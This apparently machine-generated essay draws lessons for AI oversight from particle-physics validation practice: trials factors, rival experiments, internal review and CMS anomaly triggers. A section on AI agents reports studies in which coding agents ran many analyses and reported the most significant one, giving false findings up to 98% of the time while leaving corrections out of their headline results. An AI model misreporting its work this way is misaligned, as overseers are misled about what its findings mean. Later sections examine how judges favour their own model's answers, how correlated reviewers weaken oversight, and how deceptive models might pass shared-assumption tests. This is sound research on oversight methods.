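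Neither global significance was remarkable. Chance produces a 2.0-sigma excess in about 1 in 44 searches, and LHC physicists carry out many searches. People were impressed that the two experiments agreed. Because the ATLAS excess had already given physicists a mass to check, a CMS excess at that mass needed little correction, and chance produces a local excess of 2.6 sigma only about 1 time in 200. Theorists wrote several hundred papers about what the particle might be.

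By August 2016 each experiment had collected roughly four times as much new data. Physicists now knew where to look, so the trials factor was 1. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a real particle that accounted for the whole ATLAS excess would have appeared in the new data at about seven sigma. Neither experiment found a significant excess near 750 GeV, and physicists concluded that the earlier excess had been a fluctuation.

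The global significance had been the better guide all along, but only the new data settled the question.

### What machine learning adds

A search for two photons looks for one kind of event at many masses. In anomaly searches, physicists don't specify the kind of event either. They train networks to find whatever looks unusual, which makes the number of places searched much harder to count.

CMS published its first search of this type in *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2024). The physicists looked for a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a jet with an unusual internal structure. They used five methods, one of them in two versions. Each method gave every event an anomaly score, and the physicists kept the events with high scores and looked for a bump in the distribution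 of the two jets' combined mass.

Three of the methods train a network to distinguish events in one mass window from events on either side of it. If the window contains enough signal, the network learns what the signal looks like. If it contains none, the two groups differ only by chance, but a flexible network can learn those chance differences too. If physicists then used the network to score the events it had been trained on, it would tend to give higher scores to events from inside the window, and selecting high-scoring events would create a bump there.

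The CMS physicists prevented this by dividing the data into parts and scoring each part with networks trained on the others. Chance differences in one part do not recur in another, so a network that has learned only noise selects events almost at random. The physicists repeated the training in up to 12 overlapping mass windows.

This procedure removes the artificial bump but not the look-elsewhere effect. The physicists tested 43 masses, from 1.8 to 6 TeV in steps of 0.1 TeV. With six sets of scores, there were up to 258 tests, many of them closely related. The largest excess, at 2.3 TeV, had a local significance of 2.9 sigma. Even if all the tests were equivalent to only 50 independent ones, chance would produce an excess that large about 9% of the time.

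A second version of the method had its largest excess, of 2.2 sigma, at the same mass. This is much weaker support than the agreement between ATLAS and CMS in 2015, because the two versions analysed the same collisions and differed only in whether they used information about bottom quarks.

The CMS physicists reported these figures as local significances. A correction would only have lowered them, so they did not need one to conclude that nothing they found was significant. They also ran the whole procedure on simulated background and on a control region where they expected little signal, and found no significant excess in either. These checks would probably reveal a method that often creates false bumps, but they are too few to measure a small global p-value.

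If a future search finds a large excess, calculating its global significance will take a lot of computation. Retraining makes the significance jump between windows, so counting crossings of a smooth curve may no longer work. Repeating the search on simulated datasets is still possible, but each dataset would need its own set of trained networks. Confirming a global significance of three sigma would take thousands of such datasets, and five sigma would take millions.

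A less demanding approach is to use the anomaly search to suggest a particle and new data to test it. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a trial run in which one of these methods rediscovered the top quark without labels. From the most anomalous events, physicists could tell that the source had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and decayed into three parts. This description was specific enough that they could design an ordinary search and apply it to later collisions, with a trials factor close to 1.

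### AI agents that report one analysis out of many

An AI agent that analyses data can also try many tests and report the best one. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this produces false findings. They simulated 100 datasets from an invented trial of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them.

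The researchers told agents that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and let them explore the data freely. They counted how often the reported p-value was 0.05 or less, which should happen about 5% of the time:

| Model | Reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

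Testing 18 independent outcomes and reporting the best would give a significant result 60% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests. The agents could run more tests by studying subgroups or changing the other variables in the model.

The analyses were sound. In a related experiment, the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on new datasets that contained no effect, and the programs reported a significant result only 4% to 6% of the time. Someone checking the code would have found nothing wrong. The false findings came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it.

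Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, recorded the search as it happened. They gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results in the first round, but their results diverged in later rounds, and the analyses they chose to report differed even more. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes.

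Newer models may not behave this way. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and found a similar gap with Sonnet 4.6, but none with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Yet GPT-6-Luna reported a false effect 98% of the time when asked for a compelling finding. An overseer who tested it only with opposing beliefs would have concluded that it does not select its results.

### Correcting an agent's search

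Counting an agent's tests seems an obvious solution, and some agents do it unprompted. In the job-support experiment, three of the four models corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in their work. But they never returned the corrected p-value as their main result, and they seldom mentioned the correction at the start of the report.

The count is also unreliable. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol data from a well-known study of minimum wages and employment. It counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. An agent decides what to try next after seeing its earlier results, so the number of tests depends partly on chance. A valid correction also has to include tests the agent would have run if the data had been different, just as Choudalakis requires physicists to fix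 their set of tests in advance.

Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure how strongly the agent's choice depends on the result. Their method uses the fact that researchers can reset an agent and run it again:

1. They draw many small random samples from the data and run the agent's finished analysis on each.
2. They separate the samples in which the p-value is at least as small as the original one, which they call favourable, from the rest.
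3. They run a fresh agent on samples of both kinds, with the original instructions, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.

If p is the original p-value, a₁ is the fraction of favourable samples on which the agent chooses the same analysis, and a₀ is the fraction of the others, then

corrected p-value = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

An agent that ignores the results has equal values of a₁ and a₀, and the p-value does not change. GPT-6-Luna chose the same analysis on about 10% of the favourable samples and 0.3% of the others. With these rates, a p-value of 0.01 becomes

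0.01 × 0.10 / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.003) = 0.25.

The p-value grew by a factor of 25, which plays the same role as a trials factor. With 640 repeat runs per dataset, the method reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. In the minimum-wage data, it raised GPT-6.1-Sol's p-value from 0.027 to 0.053, a much smaller correction than the one the agent made itself.

The method also misses some real effects. When the researchers added an effect that a test chosen in advance would detect 79% of the time, the corrected analysis detected it 49% of the time. For a larger effect, the rates were 99% and 88%. So a researcher who already knows what to test should still choose the test in advance.

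The replay method assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and that it selects results in much the same way from a small sample as from all the data. It also requires that the person giving the instructions not revise them after seeing results. The researchers hid any sign that a run was a repeat, since an agent that recognised a repeat could behave differently.

### When the correction carries over

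The physicists' correction should work for AI research if the overseer has a complete record of the attempts and can simulate the null hypothesis. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 independent ways to make a model more honest and reports the best, with a p-value of 0.0001. On its own, this would be a 3.7-sigma result. With 1,000 attempts, chance would produce at least one p-value that small about 9.5% of the time, so the global significance is 1.3 sigma. The record should come from the computer that runs the experiments, because an agent that leaves failed attempts out of its report may also leave them out of its own record.

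If the agent chose each attempt based on earlier ones, counting the attempts is not enough, and the overseer has to simulate the search. They could shuffle the labels that show which models received the training, let a fresh agent search the shuffled results, and repeat this many times. The global p-value is the fraction of these searches that produce a finding at least as strong as the original. Each repetition requires a full run of the agent, but that can be cheap. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent's complete analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 1,000 repetitions would cost less than $2,000. That many repetitions can measure a p-value of 0.01, but not one near five sigma.

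New data remain the simplest protection, as they were for the 750 GeV excess. The overseer can hide some data from the agent, as in a blind analysis, and use them once, to test the agent's final claim. When a language model generates or labels the data, there may be no fixed supply to hold back, because researchers can keep changing how they use the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan in advance, does not prevent selective reporting in such research. The remedy in its title is to register the analysis for the next model, which nobody can have tried yet.

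### Selecting outputs for a grader's approval

Many AI outputs have no p-value. In best-of-n selection, a developer generates many answers to a question and keeps the one that a grader, such as a person or another model, scores highest. This resembles a search over many masses, but the highest score may be due to a systematic mistake by the grader, not only to chance.

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a hard question are correct. Another 0.1% contain an error that the grader cannot see and that makes the answer more persuasive. The grader gives correct answers 9 out of 10, answers with the hidden error 10, and all other wrong answers less than 9. The highest-scoring of n answers contains the hidden error with probability 1 − 0.999^n, and is correct with probability 0.999^n − 0.989^n:

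| Answers generated | Best-scoring answer is correct | It has the hidden error | It is wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 100 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| 300 | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | less than 0.1% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.1% | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

Generating more answers helps at first, because a correct one is more likely to be among them. After a few hundred, it does harm, because the hidden error becomes likely to appear and is always chosen when it does.

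A stricter threshold cannot solve this. A pass mark of 9 rejects all the other wrong answers but still accepts the hidden errors, and a pass mark above 9 rejects every correct answer and accepts only the hidden errors. Asking the same grader to score the winner again does not help either. The 750 GeV excess disappeared in new collision data because it was a random fluctuation, but this grader would give the hidden error a 10 every time.

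Physicists face a version of this problem when their background estimate is wrong. The Gross–Vitells formula assumes the null hypothesis is correct at every mass. If the estimate is too low at one mass, a wide search is likely to find that mass, and more data will make the false excess more significant. The CMS physicists checked for this in their anomaly search by fitting the background with other curves, which shifted the measured signal by at most about one standard deviation. An overseer would have to simulate the grader's hidden errors at a realistic rate, and anyone who knew enough to do that could correct the grader instead.

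Selective reporting is an error that graders tend to miss. Miao and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a summary of each analysis their agents had chosen to report, and asked whether it contained a major methodological error. The reviewer passed 137 of 160, or 86%. It passed analyses from agents with opposing beliefs at similar rates, even though the agents' conclusions often contradicted each other. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses, and 78% of those got a pass from a majority of the reviewers. Each summary described a reasonable analysis and left out the 99 others the agent had tried.

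An error rate measured on ordinary outputs also doesn't apply to outputs chosen by best-of-n selection. In the invented example, an overseer who checked randomly chosen answers with a score of 9 or more would find 1 in 11 wrong. If the developer used the same grader to pick the best of 1,000 answers, 63% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The overseer therefore has to measure the error rate on outputs selected the same way as the developer's, from the same number of attempts.

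## Checks by rival experiments and by internal reviewers

More data can expose a random fluctuation such as the 750 GeV excess, but not a mistake in the method. To find such mistakes, physicists rely on a rival collaboration to repeat the measurement with its own equipment and on colleagues to review the analysis before publication.

### What makes a second experiment informative

ATLAS and CMS physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day in July 2012. The papers that followed gave a significance of 5.9 sigma and a mass of 126.0 GeV for ATLAS, and 5.0 sigma and 125.3 GeV for CMS. Each mass had an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV, so the two results agreed.

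The agreement was convincing because the experiments had little in common apart from the collider. CMS measures a photon's energy with crystals that light up when the photon hits them, while ATLAS uses layers of lead in liquid argon. The detectors also have different magnets, and different people wrote the software that reconstructs particles from their signals.

Suppose each experiment has a 1% chance of an undetected mistake that creates a false bump, and that the bump is equally likely to appear at any of 50 distinguishable masses. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of two false bumps at the same mass is 0.01 × 0.01 / 50, or 1 in 500,000. If both experiments use the same faulty program, that chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

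Rivalry also gives physicists a reason to look for mistakes. An ATLAS physicist who shows that a CMS discovery is wrong gains a publication and a reputation, and loses nothing if CMS is embarrassed. But analysts who know a rival's result may stop looking for errors once their own result agrees with it, which is called stopping bias. A second measurement is therefore most informative if the analysts settle their method before they can compare results.

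### When rivals disagree

In April 2011, physicists on CDF, one of two experiments at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, reported an unexpected excess of collisions that produced a W boson and two jets with a combined mass of about 145 GeV. The excess had a significance of 3.2 sigma, which rose to 4.1 sigma with more data, as it would for a real particle.

In June physicists on DØ, the Tevatron's other experiment, published the same search and found no bump. The CDF excess implied a production rate of about 4 picobarns (a unit for how often collisions produce something), and DØ excluded any rate above 1.9 picobarns with 95% confidence. The conflict showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the error. CDF physicists eventually found errors in how they had modelled the energy of jets and the background from jets mistaken for electrons. In 2014, after they corrected these errors, the bump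 no longer appeared in their full dataset.

A second disagreement is still unresolved. In 2022 CDF physicists published a W boson mass of 80,433.5 MeV, with an uncertainty of 9.4 MeV. According to *Electroweak precision tests* (2025), this was about twice as precise as the previous world average. The Standard Model predicts about 80,357 MeV. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) puts the disagreement at 7.2 sigma if CDF's stated uncertainty is right, and mentions many papers that attributed it to new physics.

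But new physics would change the W mass in every experiment. In 2024 CMS physicists measured 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, which agrees with the Standard Model and is about 5.4 standard deviations from CDF's value. ATLAS physicists got 80,366.5 ± 15.9 MeV. The methods differed in several ways. For example, CMS physicists used only decays to muons, while ATLAS and CDF physicists also used electrons (*Modeling Uncertainties on the Z Boson Background*, 2025).

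Most of the evidence is against CDF's value, but nobody has identified a mistake that explains it. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (2026) uses a combined value that leaves out CDF's result. A working group of LHC and Tevatron physicists updated that combined value in May 2026. Adjusting CDF's result to the same theory inputs as the other measurements increases its uncertainty to 16 MeV, but the result still differs from them by almost four sigma.

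### An error that only insiders could find

Sometimes no rival experiment can repeat a measurement. LHCb, a smaller LHC experiment, specialises in particles that contain bottom quarks. Its physicists measured how often a rare decay of B mesons produces muons relative to electrons. The Standard Model predicts a ratio very close to 1. In March 2021 they reported 0.846, with an uncertainty of about 0.04, which was 3.1 sigma below the prediction. Theorists proposed many new particles to explain the discrepancy, and no other experiment had recorded enough of these decays to check it.

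The LHCb physicists had tested their method on a much more common decay, whose true ratio they knew to be 1. They measured 0.981 ± 0.020, which seemed to show that they understood how well their detector identified electrons.

The collaboration then re-examined the electrons in a joint analysis of two related decays. Other particles, such as pions, were being misidentified as electrons more often than it had thought, which inflated the electron count and lowered the ratio. With stricter conditions and a better estimate of the remaining misidentified particles, the ratio rose to 0.949 in December 2022, which is compatible with 1. The earlier test had not revealed the problem because the common decay produces so many real electrons that a few misidentified particles make no difference. Theorists outside the collaboration could not have found the error either, since they did not have the detector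 data.

### Review inside a collaboration

Physicists on a large experiment review one another's work in several stages. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* describes the usual sequence. Colleagues working on the analysis comment first, followed by a subgroup of specialists. The leaders of a larger physics group then decide whether the analysis is ready for formal review by the collaboration. The paper goes to a journal only after that review.

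Internal reviewers are among the thousands of people who sign each ATLAS or CMS paper, so they risk their own reputations if they let a mistake through. They also know the detector and the errors that analysts usually make with it. Outsiders rarely learn what these reviewers know, because collaborations do not publish their internal reviews.

The reviews add months to analyses that already take years. CMS physicists published their W mass eight years after recording the data, and LHCb physicists took 21 months to correct their ratio. Internal review can also miss errors, as it did with the CDF bump and the first LHCb ratio. Reviewers tend to trust the same software and calibrations as the analysts in their collaboration.

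### How many checks is it really?

Rival experiments share some sources of error too. ATLAS, CMS and LHCb physicists all simulate their detectors with the program Geant4, and they take much of their theory from the same calculations. *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) reports that assumptions about how W bosons are produced limit the combined measurement of the W mass, because they are built into each analysis. LHCb physicists tested a way around this on two weeks of data from 2017. They first measured the muons' momentum without assuming a shape for the signal, then extracted the mass from that measurement, so anyone can repeat the second step with better theory.

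Suppose n measurements have equal uncertainties, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times the variance of one measurement. For m independent measurements it would be 1 / m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent checks:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten checks with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent checks. As the number of checks grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so checks with a correlation of 0.5 are never worth more than two independent ones.

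| Number of checks | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

Two checks with a correlation of 0.1 are worth exactly as much as ten with a correlation of 0.5. An overseer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from one very different check than from many similar ones.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

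Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. This works well if the versions fail on different inputs. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) credits John Knight and Nancy Leveson with the first large experiment to test whether they do, in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating, and ran each version on a million random test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically independent.

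*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entrance test. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. They needed the smallest circle that encloses three points but used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

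Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But the worst program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting removed that program's unusual errors much better than it removed the common ones, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

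Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

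Other researchers have applied the effective-number formula to panels of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judges, some based on related models, that checked product data for online shops. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The effective number in the last row follows from the correlation in that row.

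| Study | Number of judges or forecasters | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The high correlation in the forecasting study may partly reflect events nobody could have foreseen, but human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be worth four to six independent ones. The nine models are also older than the best current ones, though newer panels could be worse if errors become more alike as models improve.

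Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of them would have been wrong. An overseer who treated unanimity as near-certainty would have greatly underestimated the error rate.

Panels do not always beat their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. The *SynthAVE* panel, by contrast, outperformed each of its judges. An overseer without an answer key cannot tell which model is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice.

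### Judges that favour answers like their own

A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues used models as judges without an answer key and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Each judge also underrated more accurate models, because it could not give credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong. This is a serious problem for scalable oversight, in which the judge is usually the weaker system.

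Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. Style may explain some of this. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges treated the same answers, so that a strong model would not look biased just because its own answers were good. In all four model families they tested, judges gave 3 to 8 percentage points more support to answers from their own family. Text from the same family is more predictable to the judge, and allowing for this reduced the effect by 61%.

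Newer models can also prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all the answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, each judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The preference weakened slightly when the researchers revealed the names, so hiding them does not solve the problem.

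The effect seems to depend on the task. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, found no strong sign of the effect in the leading models used as judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in three model families. An overseer would therefore have to measure the effect for each combination of judge and task.

### Reviewer agents that share the analyst's model

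Just Furnish Context, the framework in which AI agents analyse collider data under a blinding rule, also imitates a collaboration's internal review. Six reviewer agents examine the work at different stages. One receives only the original request and the analysis, like an outside referee. Another compares the analysis with the framework's rules and asks what a competing group would have done that the analysis omits. A third uses code to look for impossible results, such as a negative number of events. A seventh agent, the arbiter, collects their findings, and the analysis cannot continue until the analyst agent has fixed every serious problem. A complete analysis, including review, takes roughly ten hours.

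The analyst, the reviewers and the arbiter all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A reviewer does not share the analyst's memory, so it might not repeat the analyst's reasoning, but it has the same training and probably many of the same blind spots.

The reviewers caught some important errors. In a study of jet structure, the first draft said that the data ruled out several simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewers found that the analyst had oversimplified how the systematic uncertainties were correlated, and the final version did not include the claim.

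The reviewers missed other errors or let them pass. In the Higgs-to-tau analysis, they approved a version whose first fit to the unblinded data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20, because the analyst had assigned the top-quark background an arbitrary uncertainty of 35%. The agent had already measured this background in a control region but had not used the measurement in the fit. When it did, the signal strength rose to its final value of 1.20. This is very close to the invented example of a change made after unblinding. In another analysis, the measured width of the Z boson was 3.4 standard deviations below the published value, and the agent correctly identified the cause in its report but did not fix it. The physicists who built the framework consider it typical of agents to diagnose a problem and leave it unfixed.

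The physicists also ran the Higgs-to-tau analysis once with each of two other models. A GPT-5.5 agent, like Claude Opus 4.8, got a value near or somewhat above the Standard Model prediction, while Claude Fable 5 got a negative value. All three values were compatible with the prediction because the uncertainties were so large. The runs used the same collisions, so much of the spread probably came from choices in the analysis. One run per model is not enough to tell whether the models differ or whether any one of them would vary as much between runs. The second explanation is plausible because repeated runs of one model differed widely in *HEP-Ex-Bench*.

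### When many studies rest on one assumption

Critics of plans to automate alignment research argue that correlated errors could make people dangerously confident in a new AI system. Developers would have to combine many studies into an overall estimate of the chance that the system is secretly pursuing its own goals. AI agents with the same training might produce those studies using the same methods, and reviewers with the same biases might check them. If the developers treat the studies as independent, the estimate will be overconfident even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

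Suppose a safe model passes each of ten tests, while a deceptive one passes each test half the time, independently. The deceptive model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. If the developers initially think the model is as likely to be deceptive as safe, ten passes reduce the probability of deception to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests depend on a false assumption, in which case a deceptive model would pass every one. The probability of deception after ten passes is then about 9%, and even a thousand more tests that depend on the same assumption would not reduce it below 9%.

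The critics add that the correlations may be hard to find. A group of studies can depend on one another even if no two of them appear related. The correlations can also change, for instance if a new model learns to do something that many earlier studies assumed was impossible. Choosing a few key studies would make the evidence easier to combine, but the developers would then have to trust whoever chose them. The critics say that debate and similar protocols do not solve this because they have no good way to combine uncertain conclusions that share errors.

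### Measuring the overlap and reducing it

The best reply is that developers can measure and reduce shared errors. They can give several reviewers work with known flaws and record which flaws each reviewer misses. If the misses overlap heavily, developers can replace some reviewers with others that use different data or methods, or have different incentives.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of AI-written code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by a model from another company raised this to 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come because the outside model was better at reviewing, not because it was different. Starting a fresh session did not significantly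 improve the same model's reviews.

Using judges from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's panel, however, the difference was only about 0.05, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation would make the nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

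Checking a result with different methods could help more. Testing a model's behaviour, examining its internal activity and searching its training data depend on different assumptions, so one false assumption is less likely to invalidate all three. Developers could also reward reviewers for each real error they find, which would give them a reason to disagree with the analyst, and penalise false alarms.

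This reply works best for errors that resemble the known cases. As with proxy tasks, a correlation measured on questions with known answers may be too low for questions without them. Kohli's data suggest that this can happen, since the nine judges were worth 2.7 votes instead of 2.2 on the items where people mostly agreed. Developers should therefore add to their estimate a separate probability that an assumption shared by all the evidence is false, as in the example with ten tests. They would have to choose that probability by judgment, but leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

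### What rivalry between AI developers would require

DØ physicists could check CDF's bump because the Tevatron produced collisions for both experiments. AI developers can similarly check a general claim, such as that a training method makes models more honest, by trying the method on their own models. But they cannot check a claim about a rival's unreleased model without access to it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, but those models were already public.

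To provide a check comparable to a second experiment, such an arrangement would have to include:

- **Access to the model in question.** The rival needs the version that the developer plans to use, including internally, and enough information about its training to look for hidden problems.
- **Separate methods.** The rival should choose its own tests and finish them before it sees the developer's results. Its AI reviewers should have errors that overlap as little as possible with those of the developer's model.
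- **Freedom to publish.** The developer must not be able to block an unfavourable result or withdraw access because of one.
- **Credit for real errors.** The rival's researchers should gain from finding a mistake, but a competitor can also gain from a false accusation. Somebody independent would have to examine the evidence and be able to repeat the test.
- **Time before deployment.** Physicists can wait years for a second measurement. A check of an AI system has to finish before the developer relies on it.

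Rivalry could still fail as a check if all the developers wanted the same answer. CMS physicists lost nothing by contradicting CDF, but a developer that reports a basic flaw in a competitor's safety methods may be using the same methods itself, and in that case would have to delay its own model too.

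## Validating machine learning triggers that discard data for good

Collisions that a trigger has discarded are lost for good, whereas a rival experiment or a reviewer can correct other mistakes years later. Physicists therefore test a new trigger thoroughly before they rely on it and keep checking it while it runs.

Protons travel around the LHC in bunches, which cross inside the CMS detector 40 million times a second. Each crossing produces dozens of collisions, and physicists record or discard them together as one event. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes two stages of selection. The Level-1 trigger runs on FPGAs, which are chips with configurable circuits. It has four microseconds for each decision and keeps about 100,000 events a second, or 1 in 400. A computer farm then examines those events more carefully and keeps about 1,000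 a second for full analysis.

The Level-1 trigger contains 141 purpose-built algorithms, and an event passes if any one of them accepts it. Some target a specific process. Others accept any event with enough energy or momentum, but they need high thresholds to keep the data rate down. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that these thresholds severely limit searches for new physics involving low-energy particles. If the LHC produces a particle that none of the 141 algorithms can recognise, CMS may discard every event that contains it.

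### Two detectors for unusual events

CMS physicists have added two neural networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that select events for being unusual. Both started as autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few numbers and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct common events well and usually does worse on unusual ones.

The physicists trained both networks on zero-bias data. They collect this data by recording everything the detector registers during small slices of time (Zipper, 2024). Nearly all the recorded events are ordinary, so the networks learn what ordinary events look like without any examples of new particles.

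AXOL1TL's inputs are the particles and jets that the Level-1 trigger has already reconstructed. It uses up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, along with any imbalance in momentum, which can be a sign of an invisible particle. The network compresses these into eight numbers, each with a mean μ and a spread σ. Zipper (2023), in *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger*, gives the quantity that training minimises:

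(1 − β) × reconstruction error + β × ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

where β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is smallest when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, so training pushes the means for common events towards zero. The anomaly score is the sum of the eight values of μ². If all eight means are 0.5, the score is 2, but a single mean of 10 raises it above 100. This score does not require a reconstruction, so the physicists could leave out half the network and save time. In a 2025 update they changed the score to the squared reconstruction error, according to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*.

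CICADA uses less processed data as its input, an image of 18 by 14 pixels in which each pixel is the energy deposited in one region of the detector (Kennedy, 2025, *CICADA*). The original autoencoder had about 300,000 parameters, too many for the Level-1 trigger, so the physicists trained a "student" network with about 4,000 parameters to predict the larger network's score, which is 32 times the logarithm of its mean squared reconstruction error. The student was better than the larger network at distinguishing simulated new particles from ordinary events. Kennedy attributes this to the larger network having become too good at reconstructing events, including unusual ones.

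The two networks seem to detect different kinds of events. In an early test, Quinnan (2024) set each to accept 3,000 events a second and found an overlap of only about 5% between the events they accepted.

### From software to live collisions

A network that works on an ordinary computer may behave differently on an FPGA, which does arithmetic with fewer digits. CMS physicists therefore imitated the chip's rounding during training. They then ran the same events through a software copy of AXOL1TL and a simulation of the hardware, at four thresholds. Both versions accepted 0, 29, 2,618 and 3,331 events at the four thresholds.

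The next test used live collisions. CMS has a duplicate of the last part of its Level-1 trigger, called the test crate, which receives the same inputs as the real one but has no control over what CMS records. Engineers call this arrangement shadow running. During 2023, physicists recorded the test crate's decisions on zero-bias events and compared them with the software's:

| Score threshold | Accepted by hardware | Accepted by software | Events with different decisions |
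|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 250 | 742 | 741 | 19 |
| 25 | 21,236 | 21,229 | 253 |
| 5 | 25,468 | 25,481 | 93 |

Zipper puts the mismatches below 1% and attributes them to rounding, because they cluster near the thresholds. But at a threshold of 250, they amount to about 2.6% of accepted events. The totals of accepted events at that threshold differ by only one because most of the mismatches cancel out, so the physicists had to compare individual decisions to find them.

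These tests show that the hardware calculates the intended score almost exactly, but not whether a high score means that an event is interesting.

### Thresholds set by a permitted rate

Nobody knows how often new particles appear, so physicists cannot choose a threshold that catches a given fraction of them. Instead, they decide how many events per second the network may accept, then use zero-bias data to find the threshold that gives this rate.

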